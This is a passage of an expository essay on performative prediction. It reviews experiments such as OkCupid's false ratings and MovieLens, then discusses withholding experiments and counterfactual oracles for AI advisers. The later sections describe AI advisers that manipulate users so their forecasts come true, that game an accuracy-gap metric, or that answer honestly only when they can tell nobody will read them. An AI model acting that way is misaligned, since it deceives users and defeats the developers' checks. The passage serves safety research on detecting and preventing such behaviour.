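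The result would be imprecise. If the AUC is about 0.65, the margin of error on the difference between the arms is about ±0.06. For removals in Colorado, it would be about ±0.09 because the agency removed so few children, and allowing for siblings would widen it further. For deaths in the electrocardiogram trial, it would be about ±0.04, roughly the size of the fall in the example above. These reanalyses could therefore detect a score's influence on outcomes only if that influence accounted for much of its accuracy.

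Removals deserve the closest attention because the agency that reads the score also decides whether to remove the child. If the score predicted removals better when workers could see it, they may have removed children because of their scores, or they may have found more of the children who were in danger. Comparing hospital records for the same children would help distinguish these explanations, since a high score cannot by itself cause a hospital admission.

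## Experiments with predictions shown to the public

Predictions shown to the public, such as a dating site's match rating or a newspaper's election forecast, go directly to the people whose behaviour decides the outcome. No professional can overrule the prediction before it affects them, as a doctor or judge can with a risk score. Most experiments on these predictions altered the prediction instead of withholding it, so they measured a value effect.

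### OkCupid's false match ratings

The dating site OkCupid gives any two users a "match percentage" based on their answers to questions about subjects such as religion and children. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014), a co-founder of the company, explained why it tested this number. Pairs with a high percentage exchanged more messages and were more likely to share contact details, but perhaps only because the site had told them they were compatible.

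OkCupid told some pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%, and told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Wade (2014), in *Does homogamy matter*, reports that the company showed pairs with true matches of 30%, 60% and 90% a random rating, which was wrong two-thirds of the time. OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation.

A 90% match does not mean a 90% chance of a conversation, so nobody can check the calibration of these ratings. They are predictions only in the sense that pairs with higher ratings should get on better. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, an article on the mathematics of the site, gives the results for badly matched pairs, from which the last column follows by multiplication:

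| Displayed match (true match 30%) | Chance of a first message | Chance that a first message led to a conversation | Conversations per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.2% | about 10% | 142 |
| 90% | 16.9% | 17% | 287 |

Displaying 90% instead of 30% raised the chance of a first message by 2.7 percentage points. It also doubled the number of conversations, raising the chance that a pair had one by about 1.5 points.

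The seven-point rise in the third column is harder to interpret, because it compares only pairs in which somebody wrote first, and the displayed rating influenced who did. The extra messages might have come from unusually keen users, but this could hardly explain the whole rise. Suppose everyone who would have written after seeing 30% also wrote after seeing 90%, and their messages still led to a conversation 10% of the time. The 270 extra messages would then have to account for 145 extra conversations, a success rate of 54%. The false rating probably also made people more willing to reply and keep talking.

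### Separating compatibility from suggestion

Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) reports that when well-matched pairs saw a rating of 30%, 16% of first messages led to a conversation. Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* gives 20% for compatible pairs, which must refer to those who also saw a high rating, since Rudder describes being a good match and being told so as the best combination. The four results are:

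| True match | Conversations per first message, 30% displayed | Conversations per first message, 90% displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

In ordinary use, OkCupid displays the true rating, so the company would see conversation rates of 10% for badly matched pairs and 20% for well-matched pairs, and might credit its algorithm with the whole ten-point difference. The experiment separates the effect of the displayed rating from that of compatibility. Changing only the displayed rating adds seven points for a badly matched pair and four for a well-matched pair. Changing only the true match adds six points if the site displays 30% and three if it displays 90%. Depending on which change is counted first, the displayed rating accounts for between four and seven of the ten points, and compatibility for the rest.

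Displaying match percentages at random also tests the algorithm, much as withholding them would. If half the pairs in each row see 30% and half see 90%, the displayed percentage carries no information about the true match. The average conversation rate is then 13.5% for badly matched pairs and 18% for well-matched ones. The algorithm's scores still distinguish the two groups, but the 4.5-point difference is less than half of what its ordinary record would suggest.

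Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth, presumably because 17% and 16% are so close. In a radio interview, *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), he put more emphasis on the algorithm having beaten a random recommendation. If the figures are precise enough, they support both statements.

### What the blog post leaves unknown

The text of the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so we can't tell how precise its figures are. With 1,000 first messages in each group, the seven-point effect would have a margin of error of about three points either way. With 100, the margin would be about nine points, and the effect could easily be due to chance. Even with 1,000, the true conversation rate for the myth could be between about two points below and four points above the rate for the truth. In the interview, Rudder said only that the test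 had misled a small number of users.

The post also leaves the unit of randomization unclear. If the site drew a rating separately for each pair, the same user could have seen true ratings for some people and false ones for others. The effect would then look too large if writing to falsely recommended strangers left users less time for genuine matches, or too small if users noticed that several ratings made no sense and stopped trusting all of them.

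Every pair saw a match percentage, so the experiment can't show how often pairs would have conversations without one. Suppose pairs who saw no rating had conversations 17% of the time, whatever their true match. Displaying 90% would then have no effect on the badly matched pairs, and the whole seven-point difference would arise because displaying 30% discouraged them.

Four messages are also a weak sign of compatibility. A commenter on Rudder's post described exchanging that many with highly rated matches who turned out to be boring, and going on dates with them, in the hope that things would improve. Rudder reports that exchanges of contact details seemed to follow the same pattern as conversations, though the data were noisier. OkCupid told users their true match percentages when the experiment ended, which was fair to them but limits what the company could learn from later outcomes. If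 a couple found out in the second week that their true match was 30%, their relationship a year later would reflect both that figure and the one they were first shown.

### Withholding film recommendations

MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by a university research group, recommends films on the basis of predicted ratings. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the site that withheld recommendations at random. The researchers divided the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings for each user into three groups, balanced by predicted rating. For six months, the site could recommend only films from the first group. The researchers surveyed users about what they expected of films in the first two groups, but neither recommended nor asked about films in the third. More than 1,000 people took part.

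A recommendation both reminds people that a film exists and predicts that they will like it. The survey questions gave only the reminder, so they served as a control, like a neutral letter in a trial of credit forecasts.

| Films | Share that users went on to watch |
|---|---|
| Neither recommended nor mentioned | 1.2% |
| Mentioned in a survey only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

The issuing effect is 1.8 percentage points. The reminder accounts for 0.2 points of this, leaving 1.6 for the recommendation itself. Recommendations also made users more likely to open a film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while survey questions had no such effect. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the system's prediction.

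Each user had films in all three groups, so differences between users could not distort the comparison. But the films competed for each user's time. If someone watched a recommended film instead of one from the third group, the difference between the groups would overstate how much recommendations increase total viewing. Aridor and colleagues found no sign that recommending one film changed users' beliefs about similar films, but this does not rule out competition for time. MovieLens also relies on users to record what they have watched, because it does not show films itself.

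### Predicted ratings that change opinions

A film's predicted rating forecasts the rating a user will give it, so the direct test of its performative effect is whether seeing the prediction changes that rating. The same research group had studied this two decades earlier. *Is seeing believing?* (2003), a conference paper by Dan Cosley and colleagues, presents three experiments, which Innovations Report summarizes in *Good ratings gone bad*.

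In the first experiment, users re-rated films while the site displayed "predictions" that sometimes differed from their earlier ratings. Most users were fairly consistent with their earlier ratings, but they tended to move towards the displayed number, and some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In the second experiment, users rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw the real ones. Ratings again moved towards the displayed predictions. The third experiment compared rating scales.

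The distorted predictions influenced the users who saw them, but those users were less satisfied with the site. This supports the earlier warning that readers may stop trusting altered predictions.

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) had people in a laboratory rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Higher displayed predictions led to higher ratings. The effect was roughly linear, so doubling the change in the prediction roughly doubled the change in the rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that seeing a number was not enough by itself to shift their ratings.

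A linear effect makes it possible to calculate how much a system's accuracy gains from showing its predictions. Let u be the rating someone would give without seeing a prediction, p the displayed prediction, and a the fraction of the distance between them by which the person moves. The recorded rating is

r = u + a(p − u),

and the remaining error is

p − r = (1 − a)(p − u).

Suppose viewers who see a predicted rating move their own rating a fraction a of the way toward it. If a is 0.3 and the system predicts four stars when the viewer would have given three, the viewer gives 3.3. The error falls from 1 to 0.7, and the squared error from 1 to 0.49. A company that collects ratings next to its predictions would therefore measure about half the true squared error, even though the system had not improved. To estimate a, the company can raise a random half of its predictions by half a star and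 compare the ratings with those for the other half. If a is 0.3, ratings in the raised half would be 0.15 stars higher on average.

Changing how predictions are displayed reduces their influence on ratings only a little. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but that no display removed the bias. Its appendices (Adomavicius et al., 2019) report results for seven displays of real recommendations that the researchers had raised or lowered. Ratings were about 1.0 point higher after a raised recommendation than after a lowered one when the display showed stars and a number, and 1.1 points higher when it showed stars alone. A simpler remedy, which Innovations Report mentions among the lessons of the 2003 experiments, is to let people rate without looking at the prediction.

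### When the recorded outcome is an opinion

A rating can rise because the viewer enjoyed the programme more or because the viewer reported the same enjoyment differently. The distinction matters if the system is meant to predict enjoyment, because the rating is then a measurement that the prediction has influenced, much as a visible forecast can influence which kidneys surgeons count as obstructed. If the system is meant only to predict ratings, the rating is the outcome itself and the distinction does not matter.

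Behaviour is usually better evidence than ratings. In the OkCupid and MovieLens experiments, people spent time on strangers and films because of what the sites had told them. This shows that the predictions were persuasive, but only what happens afterwards can show whether they were right. An experimenter who wants to know whether predictions change enjoyment could hide them again after the viewing and record whether people finish the series or choose the next one. A second rating some weeks later, on a page without the prediction, would also help, although people may remember their first answer.

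### Inverted popularity in a music market

A list of best-selling songs records past sales, but listeners also use it to predict what they will like. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested whether a false popularity ranking could come true. They built a website where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They later inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded, and then let new downloads update the counts.

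For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not keep its inverted order, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. The inversion also weakened the relation between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

Unlike individual ratings, this experiment measured how an effect builds up from person to person. A visitor who downloaded a wrongly promoted song raised its download count, which influenced later visitors, so a small individual reaction could have large consequences. Because visitors influenced one another, the outcomes of thousands of them were not independent. The proper unit of randomization is therefore a whole copy of the market, and a precise estimate requires many copies rather than many visitors.

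*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from an experiment of this type with about 14,000 users. It separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only the first decision, partly through the song's position on the page. Listeners then seem to have judged the songs for themselves, which helps to explain how good songs could recover from a false ranking. A good song at the bottom of the list gets few listeners, but a larger share of them download it than would download a weaker song.

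The result differs from the rating experiments, where displayed numbers changed opinions even after people had seen the film. One possible reason is that the music site recorded downloads, while the rating experiments recorded stated ratings. People on the music site also saw how many strangers had downloaded a song, rather than a prediction of their own rating.

### Asking people to predict their own behaviour

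People can also influence their own behavior by predicting it. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48% predicted that they would. When the charity's request came a few days later, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not.

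Being asked for a forecast raised the share of people who agreed to help from 4% to 31%, which cut the error of the 48% forecast from 44 points to 17. The forecast was therefore strongly self-fulfilling, although still too optimistic. The groups were small, and the outcome was only a promise to help.

Psychologists call this the *self-prophecy effect*. An experimenter cannot withhold a prediction from the person it concerns when that person is the one making it, so the control group must make no predictions. The experiment can compare the behaviour of the two groups, but it cannot calculate an accuracy gap, because the control group has no individual predictions to score.

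The effect attracted attention as a cheap way to raise turnout. Before the 1984 American election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked some students whether they expected to vote. About 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of those who were not asked, but the experiment involved only a few dozen people. When Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated it in 2003 with a larger and more representative sample, they found no increase in turnout.

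A meta-analysis by Chantelle Wood and colleagues in 2016 covered 116 published tests of whether asking people about their intentions or future behaviour changes what they do. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. For an action that half of people take anyway, this corresponds to about 12 percentage points, half of what Greenwald and colleagues had found. Even this may be too high, because journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. The self-prophecy effect may also explain part of the small increase in viewing after the MovieLens survey questions, which asked people how much they expected to like a film.

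### A small experiment with economic forecasts

Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017), in *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, tested whether a vague economic forecast could change how much risk people take. Forty students played a computer game in which each puff of air made a balloon more valuable but more likely to burst. They could stop at any time and keep the money. After 60 balloons, they read a message that economic conditions might improve, making bursts less likely, or might get worse, making them more likely. After another 60 balloons, they read the opposite message, although the chances of a burst stayed the same throughout the game.

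| Average per student, 60 balloons | Before any forecast | After the negative forecast | After the positive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puffs per balloon that did not burst | 5.85 | 5.29 | 6.24 |
| Balloons that burst | 25.2 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| Earnings in the game | 32.3 | 29.8 | 32.1 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the researchers balanced the order of the two messages, whereas the round without a forecast always came first. The students took clearly less risk after the bad news than after the good news, and earned about 7% less.

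Whether the forecasts were self-fulfilling depends on the outcome measured, although Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues describe the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Students who received the negative message were warned of more bursts, but they stopped earlier and burst fewer balloons. Both forecasts were self-defeating for the number of bursts. The negative forecast was self-fulfilling only in the looser sense that students earned less, and the positive forecast did not raise earnings above the first round. The experiment is good evidence that a forecast can change risk taking in a game. It provides little evidence about recessions, because it had 40 students and no economy in which one person's caution puts another out of work.

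### Election forecasts and turnout

News organisations used to report mainly how many votes each candidate was likely to get. Many now also publish each candidate's probability of winning, which sounds much more decisive. If a candidate is forecast to get 53% of the vote, and the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the probability of winning is about 88%.

Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested the effects of election forecasts in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In a survey experiment, people who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain who would win than people who saw the equivalent vote share, and many confused the two. In a second experiment, participants played a game in which they could pay to vote for their team and earned money if it won. They voted less often when probabilities showed a one-sided race, but vote share forecasts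 had no such effect.

*One in a Million* (2020), by Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues, reports two field experiments that suggest more caution about the effect of forecasts on turnout. Before the 2010 elections for state governors, the researchers showed American voters real polls that made the race look either close or one-sided. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little or no effect. These results do not directly contradict those of the game, because the voters saw polls instead of probabilities of winning, and vote shares did not affect turnout in the game either. They do show that people's beliefs about an election can change without affecting turnout.

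People might react more strongly to a forecast in a game than in a real election because the only reason to vote in the game is to win money. Many real voters go to the polls out of duty or to support other candidates on the same ballot. The game's forecast is also the players' only information about the race, while real voters have already heard other forecasts.

A forecast can lower turnout without changing the result. Suppose 52% of voters support one candidate and 48% the other. If a forecast keeps 5% of each side at home, the vote shares stay the same. To reverse the result, it would have to keep at least 8% of the leader's supporters at home without affecting the other side. Westwood and colleagues think that such forecasts affect the leading candidate's side more, and suggest that they may have contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Their evidence on that election comes from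 surveys in which people who expected a decisive result reported voting less, but such people may differ from others in many other ways. No experiment can settle the question, because everyone could see the forecasts and the election happened only once.

### Search rankings and performative power

A search engine ranks pages partly by predicting which ones people will find useful, and the ranking then affects which ones they visit. The company can easily run experiments on this effect, but a regulator or a researcher usually cannot. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024), Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt ran one without needing the search company's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before displaying them, as if the search engine had changed its algorithm. The researchers then compared tens of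 thousands of clicks across the arrangements.

They wanted to measure *performative power*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner had defined it formally in 2022. Let U be a group of people, F the set of changes the platform could make, z(u) the outcome for person u at present, and z_f(u) the outcome for the same person after change f. Performative power is then

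P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where "dist" measures how far apart the two outcomes are, and "sup" picks out the change with the largest effect. A platform that can change nobody's behaviour has a power of zero.

The definition counts movement in either direction, so opposite effects do not cancel. In the earlier example of an online course, the adviser's predictions encouraged some students and discouraged as many others, so the completion rate did not change. If each changed result counts as a distance of 1 and the only possible change is to withhold all predictions, the adviser's performative power is still at least 0.20.

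An experiment can usually establish only such a minimum, because the formula depends on how much each person reacts. In the online course, as many as 60% of the students may have changed their result, if some did the opposite of what the adviser predicted. An experimenter also tests only a few of the changes a platform could make, and the untested ones may have larger effects. In OkCupid's experiment, for instance, the site's power over conversations between badly matched pairs was at least 1.5 percentage points, if its published figures are accurate.

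Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt applied their findings to the European Commission's case against Google for placing its own shopping service above its rivals'. The relevant quantity was the number of visits a rival loses when Google moves it down the page. Randomly rearranging the search results measures this even if nobody knows why Google chose the original order. However, the participants had chosen to install the extension, and the experiment could not capture slower reactions, such as a shop starting to pay for advertisements after losing visitors.

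The search experiment measures the effect of position, not of a stated forecast. A page at the top gets more clicks partly because people see it first, just as a film may gain viewers because a survey mentions it. A regulator may care only about the combined effect of position and endorsement. But a company that wants to know whether its predictions are good has to separate the two, for example by telling a random group of users that the order of some results is arbitrary.

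## Testing AI advisers by withholding their answers

A search engine influences people mainly through the order of its results. An AI adviser has more ways to influence them, because users describe their circumstances, ask what to do, and read an answer written for them. If the developer later asks users what happened and trains the next version on their replies, the training rewards the adviser both for predicting outcomes and for influencing them to match its predictions. Withholding some answers at random can separate these two effects, but it is harder to withhold part of a conversation than a risk score.

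### Turning advice into a checkable claim

Suppose a shop assistant asks a chatbot whether to retrain as a bookkeeper, and it replies that this could be a great move for someone so organised. No later event could prove that reply wrong. The experimenter therefore has to make the chatbot record its advice together with a prediction that specifies an outcome, a date and a probability, such as a 60% chance that the user will be working in a new occupation in six months.

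The user doesn't need to see the recorded probability, but the advice has to match it. If the advice is enthusiastic and the recorded chance of success is 20%, the experiment will measure the influence of one forecast and the accuracy of another. A second person or model can catch such mismatches before the random draw by reading the advice alone and estimating the probability it conveys.

Recommendations are often conditional, as in "take this course and you will find work". Users who don't see the recommendation will seldom take the course, so nobody can check the claim for most of them. The few who do take it are probably the most determined. It is better to record a prediction of whether the user will have found work by a certain date, whatever they do in the meantime.

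A conversation can also give the advice away early. For example, an adviser may ask three times whether the user has considered accountancy before it recommends anything. To prevent this, the adviser can ask a fixed list of questions and then write its full answer and claim. The software makes the random draw only after that, and then either shows the answer or replaces it.

### What users get instead

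Someone who asks a question and gets no answer will probably ask another chatbot. So the experimenter has to replace the withheld answer with something else, and what the experiment measures depends on the replacement.

| Shown in the withheld arm | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without a recommendation | What the recommendation adds to the information | The choice of facts can hint at the recommendation |
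| The same answer, delayed | The effect of having the advice until the delay ends | Impatient users look for advice elsewhere |
| Another system's answer | Which system users are better off with | The other answer influences the outcome too |

Facts are usually the best substitute for a withheld answer when measuring the accuracy gap. They should come from a fixed source, such as official figures on wages and vacancies, because an adviser that selects the facts can still steer the user. Delaying the answer is a poor choice for someone who needs a job now.

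Showing users in the withheld arm another system's answer can hide most of the tested adviser's influence. Suppose each of the two advisers makes outcomes ten percentage points more likely to match its yes-or-no prediction, and they agree in 80% of cases. Where they agree, the advice affects both arms equally. Where they disagree, it moves the arms ten points in opposite directions, a difference of 20 points. The measured gap is therefore 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, although it would be ten if users in the withheld arm had received no advice. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale if those users consult a rival chatbot on their own, so the experimenter should ask them at the end whether they did.

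### Career advice with a six-month outcome

In a hypothetical trial, 4,000 people ask an AI adviser whether to change occupation. It predicts whether each person will be working in a new occupation after six months. A randomly chosen half read its advice, and the others get official figures on the occupations they asked about.

| Prediction | Arm | Users | Changed occupation | Correct predictions |
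|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will change | Shown | 800 | 480 (60%) | 480 |
| Will stay | Shown | 1,200 | 120 (10%) | 1,080 |
| Will change | Withheld | 800 | 320 (40%) | 320 |
| Will stay | Withheld | 1,200 | 180 (15%) | 1,020 |

The adviser is right about 78% of the users who read its advice and 67% of those who do not. The gap is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 14.

In the withheld arm, only a quarter of users changed occupation, so predicting "will stay" for everyone would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the adviser was. This is not visible in the ordinary record, because the adviser's yes-or-no answers did beat that rule when users read them. The adviser does have some foresight, since the users it expected to change did so more often than the others even without its advice (40% against 15%).

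Overall, the advice led five more users in every hundred to change occupation. Employment records are a more reliable source for this than a survey, because users who were told they would change occupation but didn't may be less willing to reply.

### Trials of chatbot advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has run a trial of personal advice from AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

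Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot could see personal details that users had provided beforehand. Access to these details raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice did not make people feel better. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the control group, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement than people who did not, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better. Luettgau and colleagues could not randomize who followed the advice,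 so they do not attribute the greater improvement to it.

The control group also shows how hard it is to find a neutral substitute for advice. Its conversations were about hobbies, but the chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people acted on them. The trial therefore mostly compares two kinds of advice, rather than advice with no advice.

Other trials have used different comparisons. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), some people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot while a comparison group wrote journal entries about the same topics. The conversations improved people's momentary happiness. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes a trial that randomly assigned people to different configurations of the model and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence.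 *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several institutions that the AI app Flourish improved well-being over a semester.

None of these four trials was designed to compare the accuracy of recorded forecasts between arms, though another may have been, since new chatbot trials are appearing quickly. Adding the comparison would take little extra work. In a trial like the Institute's, the model could use the opening questionnaire to forecast whether each person will carry out a particular plan by the follow-up, and the software could show the forecasts to a random half of the participants.

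Such a trial could also vary the reasons the AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad justifications. If a recommendation has the same effect with and without its reasons, users are probably responding to the adviser's authority.

### Following the accuracy gap from version to version

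Developers replace their models every few months, so a single experiment soon goes out of date. Suppose the developer of the career adviser repeats it with each new version, again with 2,000 users in each arm:

| Version | Accuracy, shown | Accuracy, withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| 2 | 76% | 67% | 9 points |
| 3 | 81% | 67% | 14 points |

The adviser's ordinary record improved by nine points, but its record when users don't read the advice improved by only one. The gap between the two grew by eight points, give or take four. Detecting a smaller rise in the gap, of three points, with 80% power would take about 7,000 users in each arm for each version.

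A wider gap suggests that the advice has become more influential. Users may trust the adviser more because it has become famous, the new version may give better explanations, or the later users may have been less sure what they wanted. To rule out a change in users, the developer can run the old and new versions at the same time and assign people to them at random. In the withheld arm, every version can record a prediction for the same users without showing it, which makes the comparison of foresight more precise.

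Even if the new version is responsible for the gap, this does not prove that it was trying to influence anyone. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a model could come to influence outcomes to make its predictions more accurate, even though nobody trained it to, including selection among models and economic competition. If a company tries ten versions and keeps the one with the best record, it will tend to keep one that influences outcomes. The influence then results from how the company chose, and the model need not represent its own influence at all.

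To test whether training on outcomes causes the gap, the developer can train two copies of the same model, one on outcomes from the shown arm and the other on outcomes from the withheld arm. If the first copy ends up with a wider gap, the training signal caused the difference. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning.

### The counterfactual oracle

The idea of training an AI only on answers that nobody read predates today's chatbots. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that an *oracle*, a powerful AI that can only answer questions, might use its answers to manipulate people. They propose a design called the *counterfactual oracle*.

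After the oracle answers, a random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing, however accurate it proves to be. The reward is therefore

R′ = I_E R,

where R is the ordinary reward for accuracy and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

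To see why this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers, take a user with a 40% chance of changing occupation. Announcing 40% leaves that chance as it is, but announcing 0% discourages the user so much that it falls to 5%. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| Announced chance | If the user reads it | If an erasure hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.40 |

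An adviser trained on answers that people read would learn to announce 0%. If its answer is erased before anyone reads it, the chance stays at 40% whatever the adviser says, so the honest answer scores best. In general, with a proper scoring rule, the highest-scoring answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the design with diagrams whose arrows show cause and effect. An answer that people read can affect the world, but no arrow leads from the world to the reward. The outcome determines the reward only when nobody reads the answer, and then no arrow leads from the answer to the outcome. The adviser therefore never has both an incentive to influence events and the ability to do so.

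Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The only correct published prediction for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

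The method can work without rewards. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes it as ordinary machine learning from examples, in which a random draw picks the training examples and the model's answers cannot affect their outcomes.

### Measuring influence and training without it

A withholding experiment and a counterfactual oracle both hide answers at random, but they use the results differently. The experiment measures influence by comparing outcomes when answers are shown with outcomes when they are hidden. It leaves the adviser unchanged and works regardless of how the developer trained it. A counterfactual oracle is trained only on outcomes from the hidden answers. This removes a reason for it to influence people, but its answers still influence them, as the companies' profits show. To measure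 that influence, the developer still has to collect outcomes for the answers that people read.

Rewarding the adviser for a small accuracy gap would be a mistake. Because the gap is a net figure, an adviser could keep it at zero by pushing some users towards its predictions and others away from them. The developer could also no longer use the gap as an independent check.

The less often the software erases answers, the longer it takes to collect enough scored ones. If it erases 1% of answers, collecting 100 scored answers takes an average of 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 questions. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 100 would need about 11,700. Erasing 10% would reduce the average to 1,000 questions, although about 100 users would go without an answer at either rate.

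A hundred scored answers also measure the adviser's accuracy only to within nine points, if it is right about 70% of the time. Narrowing this to three points takes about 900 scored answers, or 90,000 questions at the 1% rate. Each score for career advice arrives six months after the answer, and by then the developer may have replaced the version that gave it.

### When several advisers answer the same question

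Erasing one adviser's answer does not help much if the user reads the same advice from another. Suppose two companies each train an adviser with independent 1% erasure, and both advisers predict that a firm will go bankrupt. In 99% of the cases where the first adviser's answer is erased, investors still see the second's. If they panic and the firm fails, the first adviser is rewarded for a prediction that came true because investors saw the second adviser's answer. If two advisers tend to give the same answers, training could therefore reinforce self-fulfilling predictions in both.

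Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and say that nobody should ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. A company can follow that rule with its own models. For a question about a public event, it would have to hide the answer from every user. Rival companies would need to share a random draw so that they erase the answers to the same questions. If two companies each hid 1% of answers independently, both answers would be hidden only about once in 10,000 questions, and collecting 100 such cases would take about a million questions.

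Hudson's alternative to erasure is to have advisers compete, scoring each one on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An adviser then gains nothing by making an outcome easier for everyone to predict. In toy experiments, this training could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

### When an adviser can tell that nobody will read its answer

An adviser that could recognise when its answer would be hidden might answer accurately in those cases and differently in the others. Training would never correct the answers that users see, because it would never score them.

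As in a withholding experiment, the remedy is to choose the hidden cases by an unpredictable draw after the adviser has answered. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes this order for choosing training cases. This remedy fails if the developer takes the hidden cases from special test accounts, or makes the draw before the adviser answers and leaves a trace of it in the adviser's input.

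Making the random draw late does not guarantee that training produces an adviser whose only goal is to answer the current question accurately. The forum post lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. An adviser with some other goal might give a manipulative answer to one question in a hundred. At a 1% erasure rate, the developer would score such an answer only once per 10,000 questions on average, and could easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

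### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

An adviser trained on hidden answers learns to forecast what happens without its advice. Heitzig's objection applies here, because anyone who reads the forecast is no longer in the situation it describes. The imaginary company with a forecast of 6, for example, made a profit of 7.8. But if the adviser must instead give a forecast that comes true once people read it, it may have several to choose from, as in the startup example.

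Heitzig proposes removing that choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of changing occupation without a forecast, and announcing a probability p makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5p. Announcing 40% raises the chance to 50%, and announcing 50% raises it to 55%. Repeating this step moves the chance towards 60%, which is accurate when announced. The oracle reports the whole range, from 40% to 60%.

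Heitzig proves that this is the smallest interval that remains correct however the reader narrows it down. The proof assumes that the chance changes smoothly with the forecast and never falls when the forecast rises. It also assumes that the reaction to a range lies within the span of reactions to the single values in it. A user who reads "40% to 60%" ends up with a chance between 50% and 60%, which is still within the stated range.

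Such ranges can be too wide to help. In a fuller version of the startup example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, and the startup would have a 40% chance of success if the founder got no answer. The smallest self-consistent set includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. A variant that has to include every self-fulfilling forecast runs from 10% to 90%. The rule also requires an estimate of how people would react to answers nobody has given them, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain one. Experiments that alter forecasts could provide part of that estimate.

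Researchers at LawZero offer another reply with the Scientist AI, a system they are developing to predict events without preferring any outcome. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training it on questions of the form "how likely is this event if you answer q?", for many values of q. Its forecasts then account for people reading the answer, but the training never rewards an answer for its effects.

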